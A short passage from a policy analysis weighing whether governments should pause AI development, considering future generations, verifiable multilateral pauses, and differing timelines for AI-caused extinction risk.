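This comparison leaves out future generations, whose lives would count heavily in favour of a pause if it lowered the risk. It also leaves out the possibility that a pause would raise the risk. Officials can't settle the matter by improving their estimate of p(doom) alone, because they know no more about what a pause would do. A short pause that several countries could verify, and that let safety research continue, is much more likely to pass the test than a long one that a single country imposed on its own companies.

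The choice also depends on how soon the danger might come. If AI will not displace humans until about 2450, as the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration expected, governments can take years to evaluate and prepare before deciding about a pause. An official who thinks extinction is likely within three years unless governments or companies act, as Marcus Williams does, would gain little from a five-year study, because a pause might no longer be possible by the time it ended.
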